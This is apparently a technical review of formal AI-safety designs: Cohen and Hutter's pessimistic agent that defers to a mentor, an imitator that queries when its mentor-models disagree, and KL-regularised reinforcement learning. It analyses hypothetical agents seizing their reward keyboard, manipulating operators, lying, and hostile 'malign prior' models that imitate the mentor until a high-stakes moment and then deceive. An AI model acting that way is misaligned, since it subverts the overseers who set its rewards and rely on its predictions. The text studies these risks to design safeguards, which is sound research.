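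The agent can therefore fail only if the weight of $\mu_E$ drops to $1-\beta$ or below. This requires the true model's weight to fall by a factor of at least $c = c_E w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$, which happens with probability at most $1/c$, the bound in the theorem.

This proof needs only the first action of the agent's current plan, so it holds even when the agent later abandons that plan. Abandoned plans do complicate the proof about performance. The safety proof also works for the pseudocode version of the agent, which recomputes the minimum at every planning step.

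### How close to 1 the pessimism level must be

Since $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, the chance of failure is at most $(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$. To keep this bound to 1 per cent, $1-\beta$ must be no more than a hundredth of that weight. If the weight of $\mu_E$ is $2^{-100}$, then $1-\beta$ can be at most about $8\times10^{-33}$.

Cohen and Hutter think this problem is less serious than it looks. The mentor could make all the decisions for a long initial period, and the agent's posterior at the end could serve as its new prior. By then the true environment might have a weight of 0.5. With that weight and a $c_E$ of $2^{-20}$, the same 1 per cent bound requires $1-\beta$ to be about $5\times10^{-9}$.

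But this training cannot raise $c_E$, because the ratio of the two weights stays fixed until $E$ happens. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of program, $c_E = 2^{-20}$ means that adding a rule that ends all reward after $E$ to the true world's program takes only 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. A program that already simulates the world may need only a short addition to single out something in it, but a catastrophe that people struggle to define could easily take hundreds of bits. With $c_E = 2^{-100}$, even a fully trained agent would need $1-\beta$ on the order of $10^{-32}$.

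Such values can make the agent defer to its mentor for a very long time. In the earlier example, rewards might stop at any step, and the agent defers until it has seen them continue for long enough. With $1-\beta = 5\times10^{-9}$, the mentor would make roughly the first 200 million decisions, which takes more than six years at one decision per second. With $1-\beta = 8\times10^{-33}$, the mentor would make about the first $10^{32}$ decisions.

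These figures come from an upper bound on the risk, and the real risk may be much lower at the same $\beta$. At moderate levels of pessimism, however, the theorem gives no assurance. With $\beta = 0.99$, the bound is below 100 per cent only for events whose $\mu_E$ has a weight above 0.01. A later design, the Golden Handcuffs agent of 2026, has a tighter bound.

In the forum post, Cohen writes that people need to know only an upper limit on an unprecedented bad outcome's computational complexity to make the agent avoid it. That limit is enough to choose the model class but not $\beta$, which depends on the weight of $\mu_E$. A program can run quickly and still have a very long description. The designers also know neither the true environment nor its prior weight, so they can only pick a $\beta$ that they hope is high enough. Cohen notes that a less simple event needs a higher $\beta$.

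### One event at a time

The theorem lets the designers choose an event first and then a $\beta$ sufficient for it. No single $\beta$ below 1 could work for every event if the agent ever acts on its own, because every step is unprecedented in some respect. The agent's thousandth decision, for example, happens exactly once, whatever the agent does. If the plausible set includes the model in which rewards stop at step 1,000, every plan has a pessimistic value of 0 at that step, and the mentor makes the decision. The corresponding models for later steps have less and less weight, so the agent eventually starts to make such decisions itself.

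In his 2023 thesis, Cohen limits the result to "any given novel event that a mentor would never cause". A designer who worries about ten disasters can add up the bounds for each. If each bound is 0.1 per cent, the chance that the agent is the first to cause any of the ten is at most 1 per cent.

A designer could also treat "any of these ten disasters" as one event, since the histories that make up an event can be as varied as the designer likes. But that event happens as soon as one of the ten disasters does, so if the mentor caused even the mildest one, the combined guarantee would no longer cover the other nine.

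The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once runs a red light in an emergency and the agent receives its usual reward, the model in which running a red light ends all reward permanently drops to a weight of 0, because it gave that observation a probability of 0. The agent may still have reasons not to run red lights, but the theorem no longer applies to that event. "Running a red light for the second time" is a separate event with its own model and bound, but its description is slightly longer, so the guarantee is weaker. If the description had to grow with each violation, the guarantee against the hundredth would be weaker still.

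### Harm that arrives later

Actions often cause harm long after they are taken. An agent might open a valve today that poisons a lake in twenty years. Under the definition, the poisoning happens at the step that completes it, and by then the agent may have no decisions left to make.

Cohen replies that "taking an action that will eventually cause $E$ with probability at least $p$" is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent takes the action. The theorem applies to this event too, as long as a program can recognise it within the limits. He adds that this event may belong to a harder complexity class than $E$.

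Predicting an event can take far more computing time than detecting it. A program can read a sensor to check whether the lake is poisoned, but to work out whether opening the valve will probably poison it, the program may have to average over all the ways the world could develop. With ten possible percepts at each step, there are $10^{100}$ possible courses for the next hundred steps. A cleverer program might find a shortcut, but there may not be one. The designers can allow more computing time, but this enlarges the model class and makes an already intractable agent even harder to compute. An event that no program can decide lies outside every such class.

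### Actions the mentor would never take

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Let $E$ be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0 in that situation, and suppose a program can recognise this within the limits. The mentor never causes $E$, by definition, and by the theorem a sufficiently pessimistic agent is probably never the first to cause it, so $E$ probably never happens. The probability that the agent never takes such an action goes to 1 as $\beta$ approaches 1.

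This result is strong for a mentor that is a fixed program with forbidden actions, but weaker for a human mentor. People make mistakes and lose their temper, so an accurate model of a human mentor might give almost every action some tiny probability, in which case the corollary would rule out almost nothing.

The main theorem can partly fill this gap. Let $E$ be the event that the agent or the mentor takes an action to which the mentor gives a probability below one in a million. If there are 100 possible actions, the mentor has a chance of less than one in 10,000 of causing $E$ at each query, and less than 10 per cent over 1,000 queries. Until the mentor causes $E$, the agent will probably avoid all such actions. However, with the coin-flipping mentor described earlier, an agent can still choose heads more often than the mentor does without ever taking an action that the mentor would not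 take.

### No use for an unprecedented event

A second corollary, "Change is useless", concerns the agent's incentives. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if there is some future history in which the agent could cause it and still expect a positive value from that moment on. They prove that, with the same probability as in the theorem, an unprecedented event that meets the theorem's conditions is not possibly instrumentally useful under the agent's pessimistic value, because the plausible set includes $\mu_E$, in which the agent gets no reward after the event.

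They describe the corollary as fairly trivial but relevant to people who worry about what an agent might seek as a means to its ends. Suppose nobody in the agent's history has copied it onto another computer. A reward maximizer might want a copy as a safeguard against being switched off. The pessimistic agent, with $\beta$ high enough for this event, assigns no value to making the copy, whatever it could do with the copy later.

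The corollary measures value from the moment of the event, so it leaves out rewards the agent can earn beforehand. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards from 500 steps ahead onwards together add at most 0.0066 to the agent's present value. If a course of action leads to $E$ after 500 steps but adds an extra 0.01 to present value on the way, the agent may choose it even though $\mu_E$ is in its plausible set. The agent gains nothing from $E$ itself, but the earlier reward outweighs the discounted loss.

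### As safe as the mentor?

In one sense, the agent is never less safe than its mentor. If a disaster meets the theorem's conditions and the mentor would not cause it in any situation, then it will probably never happen during the lifetime of a sufficiently pessimistic agent.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent will probably not take the decisive action. The agent may still lead the mentor into situations that the mentor would never have entered alone, and the mentor may make the fatal mistake there. The theorem does not compare the chance of a disaster under the agent with the chance under the mentor acting alone.

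In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose the agent has followed the profitable course to a point where every available action causes $E$. The pessimistic value of every plan is then 0, so the agent hands control to the mentor. The mentor's next action causes $E$, so the agent has still respected the precedent.

This must happen with the coin-flipping mentor if both of Cohen and Hutter's theorems hold. Let $E$ be the event that an outside observer, who initially gave equal weight to a fair coin and a coin slightly biased towards heads, becomes 99 per cent certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice by flipping a fair coin, the chance of $E$ would be at most 1 in 99, by Doob's inequality. With the agent in charge, $E$ happens with probability 1, provided the bias is small enough.

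A program can easily recognise this event by counting heads and tails, so the precedent theorem also applies. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of being the first to cause $E$. In at least 99 per cent of cases, then, the mentor's coin is the one that lands on heads at the critical moment, even though the mentor would almost never cause $E$ without the agent. An observer growing suspicious of a coin is harmless, but the theorem would permit the same pattern with a dangerous event.

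The designers could guard against this by considering an earlier event, such as "the agent brings about a situation in which the mentor is likely to cause $E$". The theorem applies to that event if a program can recognise it, which may again require predicting a long way ahead, including how the mentor will behave. The strong guarantee requires the mentor to be trustworthy in every situation the agent could create, but people usually judge a mentor by how it behaves in the situations it gets into on its own.

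### Good novelties

The theorem does not distinguish between good and bad unprecedented events. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, then for some $\beta$ the agent will probably leave the first cure to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter write that the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty. The proof shows that no exception for good events is possible, because the agent has no evidence against a world in which the cure ends all reward.

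Once the mentor has done the new thing and received a reward, the agent is free to repeat it. The agent's range of behavior can therefore expand, but for simple and clear-cut novelties, only as fast as the mentor's. If a novelty has a very long description, however, its $\mu_E$ may have too little weight to enter the plausible set, so the agent might well be the first to try it, for example by combining a thousand familiar steps in a new order.

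A reader of the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent remarked that even extreme circumstances cannot make such an agent take extreme action. For example, if a flood were approaching and the only way to save a town were to blow up a dam, which nobody in the agent's history had done, the agent would prefer any familiar option with positive pessimistic value. It would ask the mentor when it thought the mentor might do much better, so the town would still have a chance with capable people on hand.

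### Interfering with the reward

The danger that an agent will seize control of its own reward motivated much of this research. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism removes the incentive to do so. In the earlier pair of world-models, reward depends either on the operators' satisfaction or on the number they type at a keyboard. In this example, honest work is worth 0.7 under both models. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 if the number determines reward, but only 0.05 if satisfaction does, because the operators would be appalled.

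If the number model has weight 0.8 and the satisfaction model 0.2, an ordinary Bayesian agent values seizing the keyboard at 0.81 and does it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.9$ has both models in its plausible set, so it values seizing the keyboard at 0.05 and works honestly instead. It also does not run the experiment that would show which model is right, because the satisfaction model predicts that the experiment would annoy the operators.

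With $\beta = 0.7$, the plausible set would contain only the number model, and the agent would seize the keyboard as readily as the Bayesian agent. The argument therefore needs the satisfaction model to keep a weight above $1-\beta$. Cohen expects that preventing the seizure takes a much lower $\beta$ than preventing everyone's death through the precedent theorem. That seems reasonable, since a model in which reward comes from satisfied operators is a natural explanation of the agent's experience, whereas $\mu_E$ has an arbitrary ending attached.

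However, no theorem shows that the satisfaction model keeps its weight. If a plainly dissatisfied operator enters a high reward by accident even once, that refutes a model that ties reward strictly to satisfaction. A looser version that allows for typing errors might survive, but it is more complex and starts with less weight.

Both models would also predict high reward for manipulation. If the agent could mislead the operators into being delighted with poor work, they would be satisfied and would enter high numbers. To predict low reward in this case, the agent would need a third plausible model, in which reward depends on the real quality of the work.

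The precedent theorem offers a more formal argument. Interfering with the reward channel is an event, so if it has never happened, a sufficiently high $\beta$ makes the agent unlikely to be the first to cause it. But this again requires extreme values of $\beta$, and a program must be able to recognise interference. Cohen and Hutter say they have not settled the matter. They add that, in the spirit of pessimism, people should take a worrying informal argument more seriously than a reassuring one.

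### Rohin Shah's assessment

Commenting on Cohen and Hutter's work, Shah describes the design as using the agent's own uncertainty to decide when to defer. The usual approach is to train a separate system to detect unfamiliar situations. He thinks people underrate the simple point that AI systems may not cause an existential catastrophe if they avoid drastic actions in unfamiliar situations, and that risk aversion can make them do so.

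He compares the agent with Inverse Reward Design, a method in which an agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence of what its designers wanted. When that agent meets a lava tile it has never seen, it becomes uncertain about the tile's reward, but the expected reward is still 0. Uncertainty alone does not keep it off the lava, so it also has to plan in a risk-averse way. The pessimistic agent does this by taking the minimum over models.

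Shah doubts that any method that knows nothing about human values can both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He makes the same criticism of impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. The theorem does little to resolve this doubt, because the events it covers most securely are those with short descriptions, and the $\beta$ required to cover a complicated catastrophe would also keep the agent from many harmless innovations.

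His summary slightly overstates one result. He writes that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times, but Cohen and Hutter prove only that the query probability goes to zero. If that probability fell like $1/t$, the agent would never stop querying, though it would average only about 14 queries in the first million steps.

### From the theorem to a trained adversary

Cohen's essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes how engineers might apply pessimism to systems they can actually train. The agent acts in the world and collects data. A second system, the adversary, learns a world-model from this data and tries to make the agent's rewards in it low. The adversary's model must fit the data almost as well as the best model available, to within a set margin. The agent then trains in this world-model. A wider margin makes the agent more pessimistic.

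The margin corresponds to $\beta$. If the designers measure fit in bits and include the model's length in the total, a margin of 20 bits admits models with as little as about a millionth of the best model's weight, which would be just enough to include a $\mu_E$ with $c_E = 2^{-20}$.

Cohen outlines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use) for an agent that does not lie. The trainers provide data in which every lie earned the lowest possible return. The most probable explanation of this data may be that only lies people can recognise are punished. But the adversary can choose a model that punishes all lies, including those no human could detect. The agent practises in that model, so it learns that even subtle lies earn low returns. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback, where the most probable model might punish only failed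 attempts.

He thinks the practice world is the key to handling unfamiliar situations. An ordinary trained agent may behave unpredictably when it meets something its training did not include. This agent can first try new actions in the adversary's world, so they are no longer new when it acts in reality.

This argument relies on data about lies that people have already punished, while the precedent theorem concerns events that have never happened. Mistakes in the data can therefore weaken the argument. If people miss a lie and give it a good reward, a model that predicts low reward for every lie fits the data less well, and enough such mistakes could push that model outside the margin. Cohen thinks suitable data is easy to provide. That may be true if the trainers write the lies themselves, because they would know where all of them are, but ordinary conversations would be much harder to check.

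In the theorem, $\mu_E$ belongs to the plausible set because its weight is large enough, but a trained adversary has to find the corresponding model by gradient descent. Cohen points out that the adversary's training directly rewards low predicted returns, which favors such models. Training could still produce a cruder model that predicts low returns for something irrelevant but not for subtle lies.

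Cohen applies the same method to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. In their example, an AI system predicts what a camera will show in a room that holds a diamond, and people train a reporter to tell them whether the diamond is actually still there. One possible reporter translates the information in the system's internal model into an answer. Another predicts what a human would conclude from the video, so a thief who could fool a human viewer would fool it too. Both may give the same answers in training.

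Cohen would keep many reporters that fit the training data, rather than try to select the right one, and raise the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is missing. This works as long as one of them is the honest translator. It could also produce many false alarms, because other reporters may fit the training data but wrongly report a theft in a new situation. The number of false alarms depends on how much simpler than the translator those reporters are.

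To reduce these drawbacks, Cohen suggests that an agent could be pessimistic about selected questions only. It might assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but treat the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays as an ordinary, very small risk. This would make the agent far more useful, but the designers would again have to name the kinds of harm they fear, and avoiding that was part of the precedent theorem's appeal.

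The essay reports no experiments. One reader found the method clever and compared it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce examples that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The reader was unsure how much the method would contribute to safety and how much to capabilities.

Cohen's last argument for the approach is that an overly pessimistic agent fails gracefully, by doing too little. This is true of an agent that drafts plans for people to consider, but an agent that stops partway through surgery needs a mentor who can finish the operation.

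## An imitator that asks when its models of the mentor disagree (2021 to 2022)

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that receives no reward. It tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as its mentor, and it hands over control when its models of the mentor disagree. Like the pessimistic agent of 2020, it takes a minimum over plausible models, but it minimizes the probability they assign to each of the mentor's possible actions instead of the future reward they predict. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2022.

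### Acting on the lowest estimate

The imitator needs no world-model, because it only has to predict what the mentor would do next. Like BoMAI, it has a class of mentor-models and updates their weights only when the mentor chooses the action.

At each step, it ranks the mentor-models by posterior weight, with $\pi_n$ in $n$-th place, and keeps those that pass a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\Pi^\alpha_t = \Big\{\pi_n : w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t}) \ge \alpha\sum_{m\le n} w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t})\Big\}$$

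A model passes if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, at most 100 models can pass. Any model with weight above $\alpha$ passes, so $\alpha$ has roughly the role that $1-\beta$ had in the 2020 agent.

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and queries with the probability left over:

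$$p_t(a) = \min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta_t = 1-\sum_{a} p_t(a)$$

Suppose the set contains two models and the imitator has two possible actions. The first model gives the actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The minima are 0.6 and 0.2. The imitator therefore takes the first action itself with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.2, and queries the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the two models had equal weight and the mentor then chose the second action, their weights would become 1/3 and 2/3.

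If any model in the set gives an action a probability of 0, the imitator never takes that action on its own. If all the models agree, it never queries. Unlike the 2020 agent, it asks about any disagreement over what the mentor would do, even if nothing is at stake.

Cohen and colleagues tried the rule in a small simulation of a travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by answering yes or no to four questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the mentor answers yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are about half a million possible mentors. A client quits when the recommendations clearly come from someone using the wrong probabilities.

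With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator queried about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight involved a client, so the mentor handled roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the most probable model gave one combination of answers a 22 per cent probability, but the imitator chose it with only 11 per cent probability because the set still included a model with about a four-millionth of the weight, which lowered the minimum probability. The rule worked in this simulation, but the true mentor was certain to be in a small class of models, which is a much easier case than imitating a real person.

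### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The main theorem concerns events that the mentor would rarely cause. It has two conditions:

- The mentor's true policy is in the class, with some prior weight $w$.
- The environment and the mentor respond in the same way to an action whether the imitator or the mentor chose it. Cohen and colleagues call this fairness.

The designers should also set $\alpha$ well below $w$, because the true policy stays in the set $\Pi^\alpha_t$ forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The proof uses the same martingale argument that showed the true world-model's weight was unlikely to collapse in the 2020 design.

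Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, and let $P$ be its probability if the mentor acted the whole time. Let $E$ be the event that the true policy always stays in the set. With the imitator in charge,

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B\cap E)\;\le\;\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27P}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}, \qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

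where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. As $P$ goes to zero, so does the bound. The total probability of $B$ is at most this bound plus $\alpha/w$, to allow for the case where the true policy drops out of the set.

The proof first bounds the probability of each action. While the true policy is in the set, the imitator's own probability for any action is at most the mentor's. Queries add $\theta_t$ times the mentor's probability, so each action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as under the mentor. If the first model in the two-model example is true, the second action has a total probability of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is 1.2 times the mentor's 0.2.

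These factors multiply over time. If the query probabilities along some history add up to 5, that history is at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely under the imitator as under the mentor. If an event consists only of such histories and has a one-in-a-billion chance under the mentor, its chance under the imitator is below one in six million.

However, a rare event may consist of just those histories in which the imitator queries unusually often. Another theorem in the paper limits querying only on average: the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over the imitator's lifetime is at most $s$. Among histories that together have probability $p$, the average of this sum could be as high as $s/p$. Cohen and colleagues work out how much querying this allows in $t$ steps and obtain

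$$P \;\ge\; p\,\exp\!\left(-t^{2/3}(s/p)^{1/3}\right), \qquad p = P_{\text{imitator}}(B\cap E).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the theorem.

The bound is very weak. With two actions, $w = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and only 100 steps, it drops below 1 only if the mentor's probability of causing the event is less than about $10^{-4600}$. The bound is stronger for events that the mentor would never cause. Their $P$ is 0, so the imitator can cause them only if the true policy leaves the set, which has a probability of at most 2 per cent in this example.

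Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ and $w$ disappointing and suspect that better bounds exist. In a later discussion, Cohen gave a 75 per cent chance that this dependence comes from the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

In form, though, the theorem improves on the one about unprecedented events. It compares the imitator with the mentor acting alone, so it also covers cases where the imitator leads the mentor into a dangerous situation and the mentor makes the fatal mistake. $\alpha$ depends on the weight of the true policy and not on the event, so the designers don't need a different value for each disaster. No program has to recognise the event, which may happen long after the action that caused it and may have happened many times before.

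### Learning without restarts

Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner acts in episodes of fixed length and that the environment restarts after each one, so whole episodes are independent samples from one distribution. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driver who gets a new car after every crash. But a sales representative, for example, can't restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could cover everything that clients might need.

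Even with restarts, errors can compound, because one mistake may take the learner into situations that the mentor's data never covered. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a learner errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the mentor reaches, its error rate in the situations it reaches itself is at most $T^2\varepsilon$ for episodes of length $T$. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Their improved training method lowers the bound to $T\varepsilon$, or 0.001 in this example, provided the learner can approximately recover from its mistakes.

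The episode-based theorems also assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be. Under such a limit, raising the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to 1 per cent counts about the same as raising it from 1 to 2 per cent. Cohen and colleagues consider the first change far worse, since people tend to keep the chance of the most devastating events well below 1 per cent. Their own theorem bounds probabilities directly, so it needs no limit on the harm.

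The theorem, however, requires the mentor's exact policy to be in the class, an assumption that Ross and others did not need in 2011. Cohen and colleagues admit that any computational model of a real mentor will be somewhat wrong. They suggest, without proof, that if the best available model of the mentor rarely causes a particular disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either.

Some practical systems already used a similar query rule. In a 2019 experiment, Kunal Menda and colleagues had an imitator defer to its mentor when several trained imitators disagreed, and found that this made the imitator more robust. That experiment also used an environment that restarts.

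### A claim to have solved inner alignment

In February 2021, Cohen announced the paper on the Alignment Forum under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't select a model with goals of its own. Such a model might behave well throughout training because it expects a better opportunity to pursue those goals later. One of the imitator's models of the mentor could be a program of this kind. It would predict the mentor perfectly for years, then make a false prediction when acting on it would do great damage.

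Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that Cohen had avoided the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner instead of a trained neural network. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating also selects models and can select a hostile one. Hubinger withdrew his objection and wrote that he was now much more excited about the research.

He still doubted that it would carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent finds one model that is easy to reach, while the imitator's safety comes from comparing many. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake. When Vlad Mikulik raised a similar concern, Cohen agreed that he was claiming a solution only "in theory (i.e. for idealized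 Bayesian reasoning)".

### Hostile models in a universal prior

Even an ideal Bayesian learner needs a prior, and Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign". Mark Xu (2020) expanded the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can describe an entire universe, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that people elsewhere make decisions with a universal prior. They could then make their universe output a sequence that matches those people's data up to an important decision and departs from it afterwards. The program for their universe would then be a hypothesis in the prior whose predictions were chosen by beings with their own goals.

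This hypothesis might have more weight than the true one. The true hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the data comes from. The hostile beings would simulate only places where someone is about to use the prior to make an important decision, so they have far fewer locations to choose from and may need fewer bits to specify one. If they save 100 bits, their hypothesis starts with about $10^{30}$ times the weight of the true one. Kosoy at first thought such an advantage unlikely, but she conceded the point to Christiano in the 2021 discussion.

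The argument remains controversial. One objection is that the beings would have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it, while using much less computing power than running the prior requires. A reply in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts that a hostile hypothesis must predict more efficiently than the system it attacks, but points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

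Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, had a different reason for scepticism. He argued that if a good prediction method gives serious weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation whose makers will interfere, then people should too, and it isn't really an attack. He has since partly changed his mind. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject Christiano's argument along with five others. They consider it implausible that a subroutine inside an advanced imitator would hijack the imitator.

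### How low the threshold must be

The imitator can be safe even if hostile models have most of the weight, as long as the true policy stays in the set. Suppose the true policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a hostile model gives them 0 and 1. The minima are 0 and 0.2, so the imitator queries with probability 0.8. The second action's total probability, including when the mentor chooses it, rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The hostile model's weight drops to zero the first time the mentor is queried and chooses the first action. Hostile models can therefore cause extra queries, but they can't make the imitator take an action that the mentor would never take.

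Koen Holtman, commenting on Cohen's post, showed what happens when $\alpha$ is too high. In his example there are $10^{10}$ equally weighted models, one of which is true. The others predict the mentor perfectly until a certain step, when they all predict the same action, one that kills the mentor. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the set holds at most 10,000 models, so the true one is almost certainly missing. All the models in the set agree, so the imitator acts without asking. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, the set contains every model, and the imitator queries the mentor because the true model disagrees with the others. Holtman then accepted that the approach works when $\alpha$ is below one divided by the number of models.

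To keep the chance of losing the true policy below 1 per cent, the proof requires $\alpha$ to be at most $w/100$. Christiano guessed that a correct model of a human has a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$, a decimal with about 30 trillion zeros after the point. Cohen replied that ordinary data would raise this weight quickly. He expected that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would fail to predict even the paragraph he was writing.

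But no amount of ordinary data can eliminate a model that imitates the mentor perfectly up to some point and then deviates. The $\alpha$ needed therefore depends on the ratio of such models' weight to the true policy's weight. If the ratio is $2^{100}$, the true policy's weight stays below about $10^{-30}$ for as long as all these models keep imitating the mentor. The 1 per cent guarantee then needs an $\alpha$ of about $8\times10^{-33}$.

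Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this ratio in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter, because a hostile model has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program can have a longer description than the whole. For example, a short program could search for a good model of a person and run it, even though writing the model down directly would take many more bits. With models of a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the honest one were 100 bits longer. He described himself as much more agnostic than Cohen.

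They also disagreed about the number of queries. Christiano imagined $N$ models, all but one of them bad, that spread their false predictions over $N$ decisions, so that the imitator would have to ask every time. Cohen conceded that the number of queries can grow at least in proportion to one over the true model's weight, and that the bound he proved is worse. But he doubted that hostile models would cooperate, since they would all prefer the moments when a false prediction does the most damage, and a single query at such a moment would expose many of them. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid moments when so many others made a query likely, and wait for one when a query was less likely.

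Kosoy proposed a simpler query rule for mentors who always act predictably. It assumes that the truth has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that all hostile models together have at most $\varepsilon$. If two actions are possible and neither has been ruled out, the learner asks the mentor unless the models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner then makes roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ queries. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem for such mentors, but he thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the rule unusable.

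Kosoy added that a hostile hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of the computation instead of through its predictions. Cohen agreed that his approach does not deal with this.

The theorem lets designers reduce the risk of betrayal by accepting more queries, but only if they have guessed $\alpha$ correctly. They have no obvious way to check their guess, because in Holtman's example the imitator with the dangerous threshold looks well behaved until the fatal step. A low threshold could also require so many queries that the operators are tempted to raise it. Cohen mentioned that a hostile model might wait for the operators to "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query".

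### No reward to seize and no aim to do better

The imitator has a clear advantage over the pessimistic agent on reward tampering, because its objective contains no reward and it therefore gains nothing by taking control of the operators' keyboard. It would interfere with a keyboard only as far as the mentor might, or if a hostile model got past the threshold. Its behaviour also gets closer to the mentor's over time. With the mentor who flips a fair coin, the 2020 agent must choose heads more than half the time, while the imitator's probability of heads tends to one half as long as the true policy stays in the set.

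The same property limits the imitator's usefulness. Its only objective is to resemble the mentor, so it also reproduces the mentor's mistakes, whereas the pessimistic agent might surpass its mentor. If no one knows how to cure a disease, an accurate imitation of a doctor probably won't find a cure any sooner. The imitator mainly offers cheaper labour, as in the travel agency, where the mentor had to make only a small share of the recommendations.

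Many imitations working together might achieve more than one person. Christiano was interested in using the imitator to simulate HCH, his proposal in which a person answers questions by consulting many copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. But he doubted that HCH would be safe, and small errors would add up across the copies. With $N$ copies, he thought the chance of a catastrophe per copy might have to stay within a factor of about $1+1/N$ of the mentor's. Cohen thought his approach could achieve this but had not proved it. Another option is to start with an imitator and train it with rewards, but the agent would then aim to do better than the mentor and would again have an incentive to interfere with the reward.

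## Worst-case models in reward training and harm checks (2024 to 2025)

Developers of language models already combine imitation with reward. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty might not keep an advanced agent safe, even if the original model were an ideal Bayesian imitator, and proposes the pessimistic imitator as a replacement. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published the paper in 2025, along with a related one that uses plausible world-models to put an upper limit on the risk of harm.

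### Staying close to a base policy

The original model is called the base policy, written $\rho$ here. Developers usually measure an agent's distance from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which BoMAI also uses to measure information gain:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

If the base policy takes some action with probability 1/1,000, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of about 10 bits. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. To measure divergence over an agent's whole lifetime, Cohen and colleagues let $a$ stand for a complete sequence of actions and use the observations that make the divergence largest. Developers can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward or limit the divergence to a fixed budget.

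Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could have an almost 1 per cent chance of doing something the mentor would never do, even if the base policy were the mentor's own. A finite limit on KL divergence rules this out.

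The base policy is an imitator that only approximates the mentor, which is a problem because KL divergence is not symmetric. Training the imitator makes the mentor's divergence from it small, but does not ensure that its divergence from the mentor is small. If the mentor never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it with probability 0.001, the mentor's divergence from the imitator is only 0.0014 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the mentor.

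### A small price for leaving the mentor's behaviour

A Bayesian imitator in a new situation can't be sure what the mentor would do, so it has to assign some probability to things the mentor would never do. Under a universal prior, simple behaviours get a relatively large share of that probability. An agent that maximizes reward can then look for the behaviour that gets the most reward.

For example, suppose a mentor at a help desk randomly leaves 1 per cent of questions unanswered. The imitator has two mentor-models. One is correct, and the other behaves identically until step one million, then never answers again. The second model has $2^{-20}$ (about a millionth) of the first one's weight, and no data from before step one million can change this ratio.

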